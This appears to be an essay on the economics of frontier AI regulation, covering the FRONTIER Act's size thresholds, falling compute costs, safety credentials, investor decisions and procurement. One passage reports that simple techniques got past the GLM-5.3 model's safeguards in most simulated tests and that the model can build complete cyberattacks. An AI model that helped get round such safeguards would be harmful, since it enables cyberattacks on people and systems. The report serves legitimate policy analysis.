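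Breaking the rules would be expensive for a small company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeated violations. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day. That maximum does not rise with revenue, so a company with $60 million in sales could face the same daily fine as Anthropic.

The House has not passed the bill. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the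 FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

If the bill did pass, it might save developers some work, because it would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The summary from Trahan's office cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of this kind of law.

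### How a challenger would move through the FRONTIER Act

To count as large or very large under the bill, a developer must meet two conditions. The hypothetical challenger, with $4 billion to spend and no revenue, would be neither. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to publish a transparency report and disclose serious incidents, but it would not have to undergo an audit. The same rules would apply if it spent $20 billion, as long as it had almost no revenue.

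A challenger with revenue can quickly become a large developer under the bill. Suppose it has earned $60 million from an early model and spends $150 million a month on development. After seven months, it has spent $1.05 billion. The bill applies its size test on the first day of each month, so the company becomes a large developer at the next check. Once the law had been in force for a year, the company would then have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. It might have to do both before it is a year old. Spending on security and safety evaluation counts toward the size test along with training, so a developer that spends more on them reaches the threshold slightly sooner.

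At $150 million a month, the same company would never qualify as very large, because it would spend only $5.4 billion in 36 months. To qualify, it would have to average about $278 million a month and also earn more than $5 billion over the three years. Anthropic took in $28.6 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, far more than the revenue threshold. MiniMax's spending is far below the threshold even for large developers.

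These thresholds limit the burden relative to a developer's budget. A company that only just qualifies as large has spent $1 billion in three years, so the $100 million programme would equal 10% of its development spending. For a company that only just qualifies as very large, it would equal 1%. The burden can be much heavier relative to revenue. A company that only just qualifies as large may have earned $50 million in three years, half the programme's cost, so it would have to pay for safety with investors' money.

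Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to large investments in AI research spares smaller innovators. King worries that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it has any revenue and so avoid the strictest scrutiny. He would count a developer as very large if it met either the spending or the revenue condition. His change makes sense on safety grounds, because a model can be dangerous before it makes money. It need not harm competition much either, because a company that has spent $10 billion could afford a $100 million programme.

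An exemption from hiring a licensed verifier can hurt a new developer. If government buyers came to expect a verifier's report, an exempt developer would have to seek one voluntarily. The House of Representatives text defines an assessment as a review of a very large developer, so it is unclear whether a smaller company could get one even if it paid. If it could not, the exemption would save it some money but shut it out of government contracts, unless the buyers accepted other evidence.

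### Where to draw the line

The firm a16z wants thresholds based on revenue alone. Appenzeller and Perault argue that training costs are hard to assign when one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third uses its outputs to train another. Their example is a small model that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. Its final stage of training probably cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind it at both companies may have cost close to $1 billion. A regulator could defend using either number. Revenue is easier to measure, and a company with revenue can pay for lawyers and auditors.

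In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller describes companies of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science, that spend much of their funding on computing. For them, writing an impact report is a major task, and some avoid markets whose rules are too demanding. This argument is stronger because it concerns researchers' time more than money. A small team that has raised $100 million can pay an auditor, but its researchers will still have to stop training models to answer the auditor's questions.

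However, most of these companies' own training would not come near the 10²⁶ threshold. Appenzeller says the typical start-up in the firm's portfolio builds on an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. But the American definitions count the original training run together with later fine-tuning. On a strict reading, a start-up that adapted someone else's very large model might become a frontier developer after spending very little. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would then have to provide transparency and incident reports, but it would need an audit only if it had also spent $1 billion.

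Appenzeller also calls any fixed compute threshold "a time bomb", because chips keep getting faster. He estimates that they improve a thousandfold in ten years and expects that a hobbyist will eventually cross the threshold at home. That is a long way off for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A single H800 would need about 9,000 years to perform that many, and a chip a thousand times faster would still need about nine years. Falling prices will bring smaller companies over the threshold much sooner than hobbyists, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its thresholds in response.

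Revenue thresholds are also hard to set. The a16z conversation mentions a company that reached sales of $500 million a year after about 15 months with few employees, which would put it in the same Californian category as Google. (That figure is a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, so the company would cross the legal line somewhat later.) A high threshold avoids this problem but can exempt companies that a frontier AI rule should cover. Appenzeller and Perault speak favourably of a Texas proposal set at $100 billion, which would exempt Anthropic, whose revenue would be about $68 billion a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

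Anthropic's draft bill sets a much lower threshold, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that it treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes him as saying the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is right that the threshold is low, since a training run of that size costs about $16 million by the cost formula. Appenzeller says a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough for six such runs.

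Whether the bill would apply to those students depends on its other conditions. IT之家's report of Anthropic's proposal describes rules for large developers, and a firm condition on company size would protect most start-ups whatever the compute threshold. Without one, Sacks's objection is strong. The EU uses the same threshold without a revenue test, so a start-up that trains a model of that size and sells it in Europe already has to take it into account.

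A higher compute threshold can instead miss developers at the frontier. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so California, New York and the FRONTIER Act would not count them as frontier models. Anthropic would still be covered if any of its models exceeded the threshold, but a more efficient challenger might reach the frontier without ever legally becoming a "frontier developer". The FRONTIER Act lets the government raise the threshold but not lower it. King, who foresaw this problem, would allow both, or let a model qualify through its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

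Challengers would probably do best with a low or capability-based threshold for models and a high threshold for company spending. Developers of powerful models would then have to report on them, but only those with large budgets would have to pay for audits. Adding a revenue test would give little extra protection, and it would exempt the richest newcomers.

### Whether AI could do the compliance work

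Compliance may also become cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI agents will soon be able to run safety tests, look for security flaws, draft transparency reports, track changes in the law and correspond with regulators. A seven-person company could then meet duties that now require a legal department. Unlike thresholds, which exempt only small companies, automation would lower costs for every company.

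The paper suggests writing this into law through an "automatability trigger", under which a rule would take effect only once the government finds that an automated tool can do the work accurately and cheaply. In the paper's example, the tool checks whether models could help someone engineer a pathogen. It must wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and every company must be able to use it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model. The dangerous capability could arrive before the tool does, and the paper acknowledges that a trigger could bring rules into force too late.

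Automation would have reduced most of the costs in The Future Society's estimate. Staff time and documents make up nearly all of the €823,662 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and an AI agent could do much of that work. The larger costs that the estimate omitted are harder to remove. An agent cannot guard a data centre or shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a rule that a developer must hold back a model's weights for six months, and some tests need people to try to misuse the model. Automation would therefore mostly reduce costs that a challenger with billions of dollars could already afford.

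A smaller challenger would gain more, provided it can buy the tools at a reasonable price. But the incumbents have the strongest general models, so the challenger might have to buy its compliance software from them. The paper proposes that regulators give approved tools special legal standing only when several vendors offer them, since a single seller could keep most of the savings for itself.

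## What happens as older capabilities become cheaper to match?

For a developer trying to reach the frontier, a fixed safety cost takes up a shrinking share of a growing budget. For a follower, a company that only aims to match the best models of a year or two ago, that share may grow, because its computing bill falls quickly while the price of a safety programme may hardly change. The argument that compute dwarfs every other cost therefore weakens over time for followers.

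### How fast the cost falls

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that a given capability becomes cheaper to reproduce because computing power gets cheaper and better training methods need less of it. Gains from better methods, known as algorithmic efficiency, cut the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019.

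*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, for recent language models, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, then relates each model's position to its training compute.

*Capability = k × ln(operations) + b*

The slope k measures how much a developer gains from extra compute if its methods and data stay the same. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each released in several sizes. The term b, which measures the quality of the methods, rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The operations needed for a given score therefore fall each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 5.9.

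This estimate is very rough. The slope from Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, the slope from Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower estimate of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study.

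A follower's costs could fall faster than sixfold, because Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, a shortcut only followers can take. Costs could also fall more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If that pattern holds, a follower that trains with less compute each year also gets less benefit from the new methods. However, the paper extrapolates from very small experiments across about five orders of magnitude.

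Epoch AI's data on individual models show how large the savings can be. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Three months later, DeepSeek released a version of R1 that scored the same on Epoch's capability index and took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the H800 prices used earlier, the first training run would cost about $53 million and the second about $6 million. The two companies may already have differed in efficiency, so this comparison can't establish how quickly costs fall each year.

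### How far behind the followers are

The best-known followers publish open-weight models, and several people have measured how long these take to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

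Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, although some of the scores behind that figure come from only a few tests.

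All of these figures probably understate how far followers lag behind the leading developers. Raschka points out that leading developers may have had equally good models privately before release, and benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is at work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

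The Washington think tank CNAS expected older capabilities to spread more slowly than they now seem to be spreading. Its *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected that better chips and algorithms together would cut the cost of any given capability about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. If algorithms alone cut the cost sixfold a year, a thousandfold fall would take less than four years. CNAS also expected developers cut off from better chips to trail the frontier by two to three years. Chinese open-weight developers are only months behind, though this would not refute the forecast if they have still been able to use newer chips. CNAS's broader forecast, that a few companies would be at the frontier and capabilities would spread quickly behind them, has held up well.

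*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, predicted that regulators would have few models to oversee because dangerous capabilities would require very large investments. It cited a forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2027. But by September 2026, a model from Z.ai could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Z.ai had spent only $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. It has probably spent more since, but a regulator that watched only for billion-dollar runs could easily have missed the model.

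### A fixed safety programme on a shrinking budget

Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to develop today and every developer must run a $20 million safety programme. The cost of matching that model then falls sixfold a year, while the cost of reaching the frontier grows 2.4-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a challenger's budget.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Safety programme as a share of that cost | Safety programme as a share of the cost of the current frontier |
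|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | $167 million | 12% | 0.8% |
| 2 | $28 million | 72% | 0.3% |
| 3 | $4.6 million | 432% | 0.1% |

The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. The share after three years is 16% if costs only halve each year, but it reaches 200% after two years if they fall tenfold each year.

The example also assumes that the whole cost of development falls as fast as the number of operations, but wages do not. Twenty researchers at the €424,906 salary in The Future Society's estimate would cost about €8.5 million a year. Adding that cost to the last row would lower the share from 432% to under 150%, which is still more than the rest of the budget.

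Entry can become easier even when the safety programme makes up a very high share of the total cost. With the programme included, that total falls from $1.02 billion to less than $25 million in three years, so many more companies could afford it. But it can't fall below the $20 million that the programme costs. In the third year, a start-up with $10 million could pay for the training but not the safety programme, while a rival that avoided the requirement would spend less than a fifth of the full cost for the same model.

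For Moonshot and the other leading open-weight developers, however, compute is still the dominant cost. With costs falling sixfold a year, a lag of three to seven months brings the $1 billion down to between about $640 million and $350 million, and the programme would cost 3% to 6% of that.

A follower that always stays one year behind the frontier also spends a falling share on safety. It spends $167 million in the first year, $400 million in the second and $960 million in the third, because the models it copies are getting more expensive. The $20 million safety programme, repeated every year, equals 12% of that spending, then 5%, then 2%. The share rises steeply only for companies that stop at a fixed capability, such as one that builds a model for a single industry and has no use for a better one.

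### Which followers a rule would cover

These shares matter only if the rule applies to the follower, which depends on what the rule measures. A spending threshold would stop covering low-spending followers almost immediately. A company that spends $167 million next year to match today's model would be far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in development spending. But the bill adds up spending over 36 months. A follower that stays one year behind would have spent $567 million after two years and about $1.5 billion after three. It would become a large developer during its third year if it also had enough revenue, and by then it could afford the programme.

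One effect of a fixed compute threshold is to exempt followers as the compute needed to match older models falls. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, so a follower would fall below the American thresholds at once and below the European threshold of 10²⁵ during the second year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 already fall on different sides of the European threshold, despite their equal scores.

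Each operation also gets cheaper, which lets companies with smaller budgets reach the threshold. A company that spends $100 million on each final training run could buy about 6 × 10²⁵ operations today. If the price of an operation halves every two years, the same budget would buy more than 10²⁶ in about 16 months. A fixed threshold would therefore come to cover a company that puts its savings into a bigger model, but not one that keeps the savings and trains models of the same size.

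*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if developers can train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, governments must lower the threshold. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, they would have to divide it by six every year. Each cut would also cover developers whose less efficient methods use as much compute to produce weaker, perhaps harmless models. *Certified Safe* listed the risk that a compute threshold may fail to filter out safe models among the main difficulties of its own plan.

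A capability test avoids that problem by covering every developer whose model reaches a given level, whatever it spent. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 strengthened the case for such a test in September 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

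A capability test would catch the next model like this one, which a spending threshold might miss. But under that test, the follower in the table would have to find $20 million on a budget of $28 million. A regulator could reduce this conflict by requiring less of followers. Inventing a reliable test for a dangerous capability takes a lot of expert time, but repeating a published test on another model should be much cheaper. The cost of preventing misuse is harder to reduce, especially for an open-weight developer.

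### Whether a follower needs the credential

If the credential is optional, a follower may be able to ignore it. Training a model to match a two-year-old capability with 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations would take about a thousand H800 chips for three months and cost around $4.5 million. A company that needs so few old chips would gain little from priority access to the newest ones, and it would not have to persuade investors to risk billions.

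There are also customers for older capabilities. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Mozilla finds that either kind of model is adequate for tasks that take less than eight hours. It also finds that the best open model scores only three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and costs 60% as much. A business that wants to summarise its customers' emails has little reason to pay for a frontier model or to ask for evidence that the model cannot help build a weapon.

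This reply fails if the law requires the credential at a certain level of capability, because the follower then has to pay for it whether or not it wants the benefits. It also fails if buyers care more about how they will use a model than about its age. A hospital or a bank might demand the same credential for a cheap older model as for the latest one.

Incumbents sell cheaper models too. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 148.7 in March 2026, almost as high as the 150.0 of its full-sized GPT-5 from the previous August. A follower with a model at that level would compete with a company that already had most of a safety programme for its larger models and could spread the cost over far more customers. If buyers can get a certified model of the same quality for a similar price, a follower without certification has to charge less.

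A follower may also decide to develop frontier models itself. At the growth rates in the example, developing a frontier model costs about 14 times as much as matching last year's. The company would need new investors and a large supply of recent chips, so benefits it could previously ignore would start to matter. If the standard required a long safety record, a company that had skipped the programme while it was small could not buy one, however much money it had raised.

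## Can a small requirement decide whether an expensive entry goes ahead?

A challenger without a credential can still train a model if investors will pay for it. Investors will decide based on the return they expect.

*Fund entry if p × V > C*

C is the cost of entry, V is what the company will be worth if it succeeds, and p is the chance that it does. C and V are in today's money, and a company that fails is worth nothing.

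Suppose a challenger must spend C = $5 billion for a p = 20% chance of building a business worth V = $30 billion. Investors expect $6 billion back on average, a gain of $1 billion. A $20 million credential reduces that gain to $980 million. The fee would have to be fifty times higher, or $1 billion, to stop the project on its own.

Losing the benefits that require the credential is much worse for the challenger. If contracts reserved for certified developers account for 10% of V, being unable to bid for them lowers V to $27 billion and the expected gain to $400 million. If the challenger loses more than one sixth of V, the expected gain becomes negative and the project does not go ahead.

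Chip prices affect the cost, C. If compute makes up 80% of C, a 20% rise in chip prices adds $800 million to it and leaves a gain of $200 million. Without suitable chips, p is zero, so the size of V doesn't matter.

The challenger could survive either the lost contracts or the more expensive chips alone. If it faces both, it expects to get back $5.4 billion on a cost of $5.8 billion, and investors should refuse to fund it. The two conditions are then ancillary barriers that together form a primary barrier.

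### If the prize is ten times larger

These results depend on the expected return being only a fifth higher than the cost. Many AI investors hope for far more. If V is $300 billion and nothing else changes, the expected gain is $55 billion.

| What happens to the challenger | Expected gain if V = $30 billion | Expected gain if V = $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | $55 billion |
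| It pays $20 million for a credential | $0.98 billion | $54.98 billion |
| It loses 10% of V | $0.4 billion | $49 billion |
| It pays 20% more for chips | $0.2 billion | $54.2 billion |
| It loses 20% of V | a loss of $0.2 billion | $43 billion |
| It cannot get chips | no project | no project |

With the larger prize, the challenger could lose nine tenths of V and still be worth funding, and only a complete lack of chips would stop it.

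Credentials are too cheap to matter only if every serious challenger can get one in time, and so loses only the fee, or if the payoff is so large that a challenger could go ahead without the benefits. If a challenger may fail to get a credential, and its project is so close to breaking even that losing the benefits would stop it, then the requirement matters.

A larger prize makes weaker companies worth considering, so losing 10% of V can still rule some challengers out. At V = $30 billion, investors need p to be above 16.7%, and the loss raises that minimum to 18.5%. At V = $300 billion, the minimum rises from 1.67% to 1.85%, and some companies' chances will fall between those two figures. But nobody can estimate a start-up's chances that precisely, so in practice the loss would be one of many considerations for investors.

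### Why the cost may grow with the prize

C would also probably not stay at $5 billion if V rose tenfold. The economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton studied industries in which companies compete by spending more on quality. In *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (1987), they conclude that a few firms must dominate some of these industries, however large the economy becomes.

Berry and Waldfogel (2002), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, set out the reasoning with a simple expression for a company's profit.

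*Profit = market size × profit per head of population − fixed cost of quality*

Profit per head depends on the quality of a company's product and of its rivals' products. If the market doubles, better quality earns twice as much but costs no more to create, so companies have reason to spend more on it. When quality adds little to the cost of serving each customer, the company with the better product can also undercut the other on price. A larger market then leads to higher spending and better products but doesn't make room for many more companies.

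Berry and Waldfogel contrast newspapers with restaurants. A newspaper pays its reporters the same however many copies it sells, whereas a better restaurant has to spend more on every meal. Even if a good French restaurant sold its food at cost, some people would still choose McDonald's for its lower prices. The American metropolitan areas in their data averaged about three daily newspapers and more than 470 restaurants. Those averages fit the theory but do not prove it, since the two businesses differ in many other ways.

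AI seems closer to newspapers. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on R&D, which does not grow with each new customer. Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find significant economies of scale in the most capable general-purpose models, which they think may lead to more concentration. The comparison is imperfect because better models can also cost more to run, which leaves room for cheaper ones.

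If the cost of reaching the frontier rises as fast as the prize, the large margin disappears. With C = $50 billion and V = $300 billion, the expected gain is $10 billion, and losing 10% of V cuts it to $4 billion, the same 60% drop as in the original example. The fee shrinks relative to C as the industry grows, but losing a given share of revenue can be as damaging as before.

### Why investors might refuse a profitable project

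Outsiders may refuse to fund a project even when its expected return exceeds its cost, although the funding rule assumes they will fund any such project. *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1997) explains why. In its model, the people running a company can neglect the project for some private benefit, which makes it less likely to succeed. To stay diligent, they need a large enough share of the return if the project succeeds, so the company can promise outsiders only what remains. Holmstrom and Tirole call the expected value of that remainder "pledgeable" income.

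*Pledgeable income = p × (V − B ÷ Δp)*

Founders who neglect the project gain a private benefit worth B but reduce their chance of earning the reward for success by Δp. The reward must therefore be at least B ÷ Δp to deter neglect.

Suppose the challenger's founders would rather do research that interests them than build a product customers want. Doing that research is worth $750 million to them, but would cut the chance of success from 20% to 10%. To keep them working on the product, the company must promise them $7.5 billion of the $30 billion it would receive if it succeeds. That leaves $22.5 billion for outside investors, which is worth $4.5 billion at a 20% chance of success. The project costs $5 billion, so the company needs $500 million of its own, even though the project's expected gain is $1 billion.

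If the challenger now loses 10% of V, pledgeable income drops to $3.9 billion and the company needs $1.1 billion of its own. The project would still make $400 million on average, so it passes the simple test. But the credential would stop a company with only $500 million from going ahead, because outsiders would not cover the remaining $600 million.

How often this would happen depends on the private benefit, which is hard to measure. If that benefit were worth less than $200 million, outsiders would fund the whole project even after the loss. An incumbent with large profits also needs less outside money. Holmstrom and Tirole find that when capital becomes scarce, the companies with the least capital of their own lose funding first, which broadly matches what happened to small firms in the credit crunches around 1990. A challenger could probably overcome a missing credential more easily while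 investors were eager to fund AI than after they became cautious.

Investors may also prefer to wait until they know whether the challenger will get its credential. Pindyck (2005) argues that a company that invests under uncertainty gives up the option to wait for more information. He counts the value of that option as a sunk cost, as relevant as the cost of a factory.

Suppose the certifier will decide in a year and the challenger has an even chance of getting the certificate. With the certificate, the project gains $1 billion. Without it, the challenger loses 20% of V and the project loses $200 million. Investing today therefore gains $400 million on average, ignoring the fee. Investors who wait and put money in only if the certificate is granted gain $500 million on average, so waiting is better even though investing today would be profitable.

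That changes if a year's delay reduces the gain from a certified project by more than $200 million. It easily could in an industry that replaces its leading models within months, and investors would then do better to take the risk immediately. Still, the direct cost of entry can be a poor measure of how strongly companies are deterred from entering. In *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, Pindyck calculates that the full risk-adjusted cost is far larger than the direct cost under reasonable assumptions.

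### What incumbents could gain

A requirement that hurts challengers can be profitable for the companies already in the market. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells cheaply to drive out a smaller one, losing money at first that it can only hope to recover later. Raising a rival's costs can pay immediately, even if the rival stays in the market, because the rival sells less and the dominant company can raise its price or take a larger share. The paper mentions a compulsory product standard as an example, since it may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

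Salop and Scheffman model one dominant company that sets the price and many small ones that follow it. If raising rivals' costs does not change what customers want to buy, the strategy is profitable when it raises the price by more than it raises the dominant company's average cost. The two economists derive a limit on how much the strategy can cost that company.

*Rise in its average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s)]*

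Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and m is the dominant company's share of the market. The elasticities d and s measure how strongly customer demand and the small companies' output, respectively, respond to price. With m = 80%, d = 1 and s = 2, the divisor is 3.5. A standard that adds $1 to the small companies' marginal cost then benefits the dominant company as long as its own average cost rises by less than about 29 cents.

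This model applies only partly to a credential. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional research concerned variable costs, which rise with output. The fee for a credential is mostly fixed. Once a challenger has paid it, the fee gives the company no reason to serve fewer customers or charge more, so it helps the incumbents only if it keeps the challenger out. The model applies better to expensive chips, because a developer needs computing power to answer every request.

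Two American court cases discussed by Salop and Scheffman suggest ways a safety scheme could go wrong. In one, the retailer Broadway-Hale allegedly persuaded suppliers not to sell to its competitor Klor's. Chip makers that refused to supply uncertified developers could have a similar effect, whatever their motives. The other case, *Pennington*, involved an industry-wide wage agreement. According to the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis, the agreement raised costs more for small, labour-intensive companies than for large, mechanised ones. A safety standard that required a big permanent safety team could affect small and large developers just as unevenly.

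The theory identifies a motive but doesn't show that any AI company has acted on it. Salop and Scheffman also allow that a measure that raises costs can benefit customers by making the product more valuable to them. If a safety standard made hospitals willing to use AI they had previously avoided, both the hospitals and the developers that met the standard could benefit.

### European start-ups after the privacy law

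The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some idea of how investors react to a new requirement. It regulates the use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018.

Jia, Jin and Wagman studied the law's effect on venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies. They used two commercial databases to compare how the number of technology deals changed in the EU and in the United States. They used the American change to estimate what would have happened in the EU without the law. This works only if deal numbers in both places would otherwise have followed similar trends, and the researchers saw no noticeable difference between the trends before 2016.

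After enforcement of the GDPR began, the monthly number of deals for EU companies fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. A comparison with other countries gave a similar result. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the fall was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that depended heavily on data. The study's journal article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports a much smaller effect between the law's adoption and its enforcement. If AI investors behaved the same way, a newly announced credential might have little effect on funding until buyers began to ask for it.

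The same researchers found that, compared with the United States, deals with foreign investors fell by 22.2% in the EU, while deals with investors from the company's own country fell by 12.1%. A later study with a different design, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found a similar result. It compared industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use less, on both sides of the Atlantic. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

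The difference between foreign and local investors is the most useful result for the argument about credentials. A start-up's compliance bill is the same whoever funds it, so the bill alone can't explain why foreign investors pulled back further than local ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors knew more about how strictly the authorities would enforce the law, and that they had fewer good alternatives elsewhere. Only the first explanation involves uncertainty. If it is right, unclear rules can put off investors even when compliance is affordable.

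The study has serious limits as a guide to frontier AI. Unlike a safety-linked benefit, which is optional, GDPR is a legal duty that applies to almost everyone. The companies were mostly ordinary technology start-ups, and few of them probably resembled a developer raising billions. The main study covers less than a year of enforcement, and the effect was largest in the first six months. Some investors may also have moved their money from Europe to America, which would widen the gap between the two by more than it reduced total investment. Jia and colleagues warn that their results are difficult to generalise, even to other privacy laws.

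### When a credential helps a newcomer

A small requirement can also let a challenger in, because a credential can attract customers and investors who would otherwise have stayed away. Suppose investors give an unknown challenger a 16% chance of success because hospitals and banks are reluctant to buy from a company without a record. They expect $4.8 billion back on a $5 billion project and turn it down. If a $20 million certificate reassures enough buyers to raise the chance to 18%, the expected return rises to $5.4 billion, which is $380 million more than the project and certificate cost together, and the investors go ahead.

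Incumbents probably gain less from the same certificate, since buyers already know them. An open credential could therefore narrow their lead, but only if the scheme refuses some developers. If every applicant passes, buyers can't use the credential to distinguish a careful newcomer from a careless one.

Holmstrom and Tirole describe a similar effect in finance. A well-informed investor, such as a venture capital firm, can watch a company closely and leave its founders less room to neglect the project. Once that investor has put in enough of its own money, others are willing to invest too. In the earlier example, the company needed $500 million of its own. Suppose such an investor spends $100 million on monitoring, which reduces the founders' private benefit from $750 million to $500 million, and invests another $100 million in the company. Other outsiders will then provide $4.8 billion,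 so the company needs only $100 million of its own.

But unlike that investor, who loses money if the company fails, a safety auditor collects its fee either way. Investors also learn little from a safety audit about whether the founders are building something people will buy, because the audit checks whether a model is dangerous. An auditor that had to pay part of the damages when a model it certified caused harm would be closer to the investor in the theory. Even a useful check can burden small companies more, because, as Holmstrom and Tirole note, monitoring costs small and large firms the same amount, which is a larger share of a small firm's capital.

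### Getting the credential in time

Whether the credential helps or hurts depends largely on the challenger's chance of getting it. Suppose 30% of V depends on the credential, and the challenger has to pay $20 million to apply whether or not it succeeds.

| Chance of getting the credential in time | Expected gain after the fee |
|---|---|
| 100% | $980 million |
| 75% | $530 million |
| 50% | $80 million |
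| 25% | a loss of $370 million |

The project stops being worth funding when the chance falls below about 46%. The fee and the value of the contracts are the same in every row, so two people could agree on both and still disagree about whether the scheme is a barrier. Belfield's point that compliance is a small part of development costs applies to the first row. The investors' worry about young companies makes most sense in the last two rows.

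Getting the credential late can do as much harm as never getting it. If investors want a return of 20% a year, delaying all of the company's income by a year cuts the expected return from $6 billion to $5 billion, which eliminates the gain. If the delay affects only the 30% of V that depends on the credential, the gain falls by $300 million, still fifteen times the fee. This assumes that the contracts are still available a year later. If the government has signed long agreements with the incumbents by then, the challenger may have lost them for good.

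Nobody knows how long it would take to certify a frontier developer, because the requirements are still undecided. Testing a finished model could be much quicker than building up a safety record, especially if a new developer could see the criteria before it started training. A provisional certificate would let the developer bid for contracts during the review, though buyers would have to accept some risk that it would fail the review.

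The certifier's independence also matters, because these details leave it a lot of discretion. Even without charging a high fee, it could exclude a challenger by asking for another round of tests or preferring the methods that established developers already use. A government agency might do this out of caution, since it would take the blame for approving a dangerous model but not for delaying a harmless one. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have a more direct conflict of interest if it certified their challengers.

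## Does government and corporate purchasing decide which challengers are funded?

A challenger in the investment example could lose its funding if its expected value fell by a fifth. A purchasing rule could cause a loss that large. It removes the restricted contracts from the challenger's plan, and it may also alarm customers and investors outside government, who may assume that officials know something they don't. The US government's direct AI contracts have been small compared with the cost of reaching the frontier. In 2026, however, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic unsettled many commercial customers, and Anthropic feared losing far more than the Pentagon had agreed to spend.

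### What the Pentagon's contracts are worth

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The government may pay much less, so comparisons based on that ceiling can overstate the money involved.

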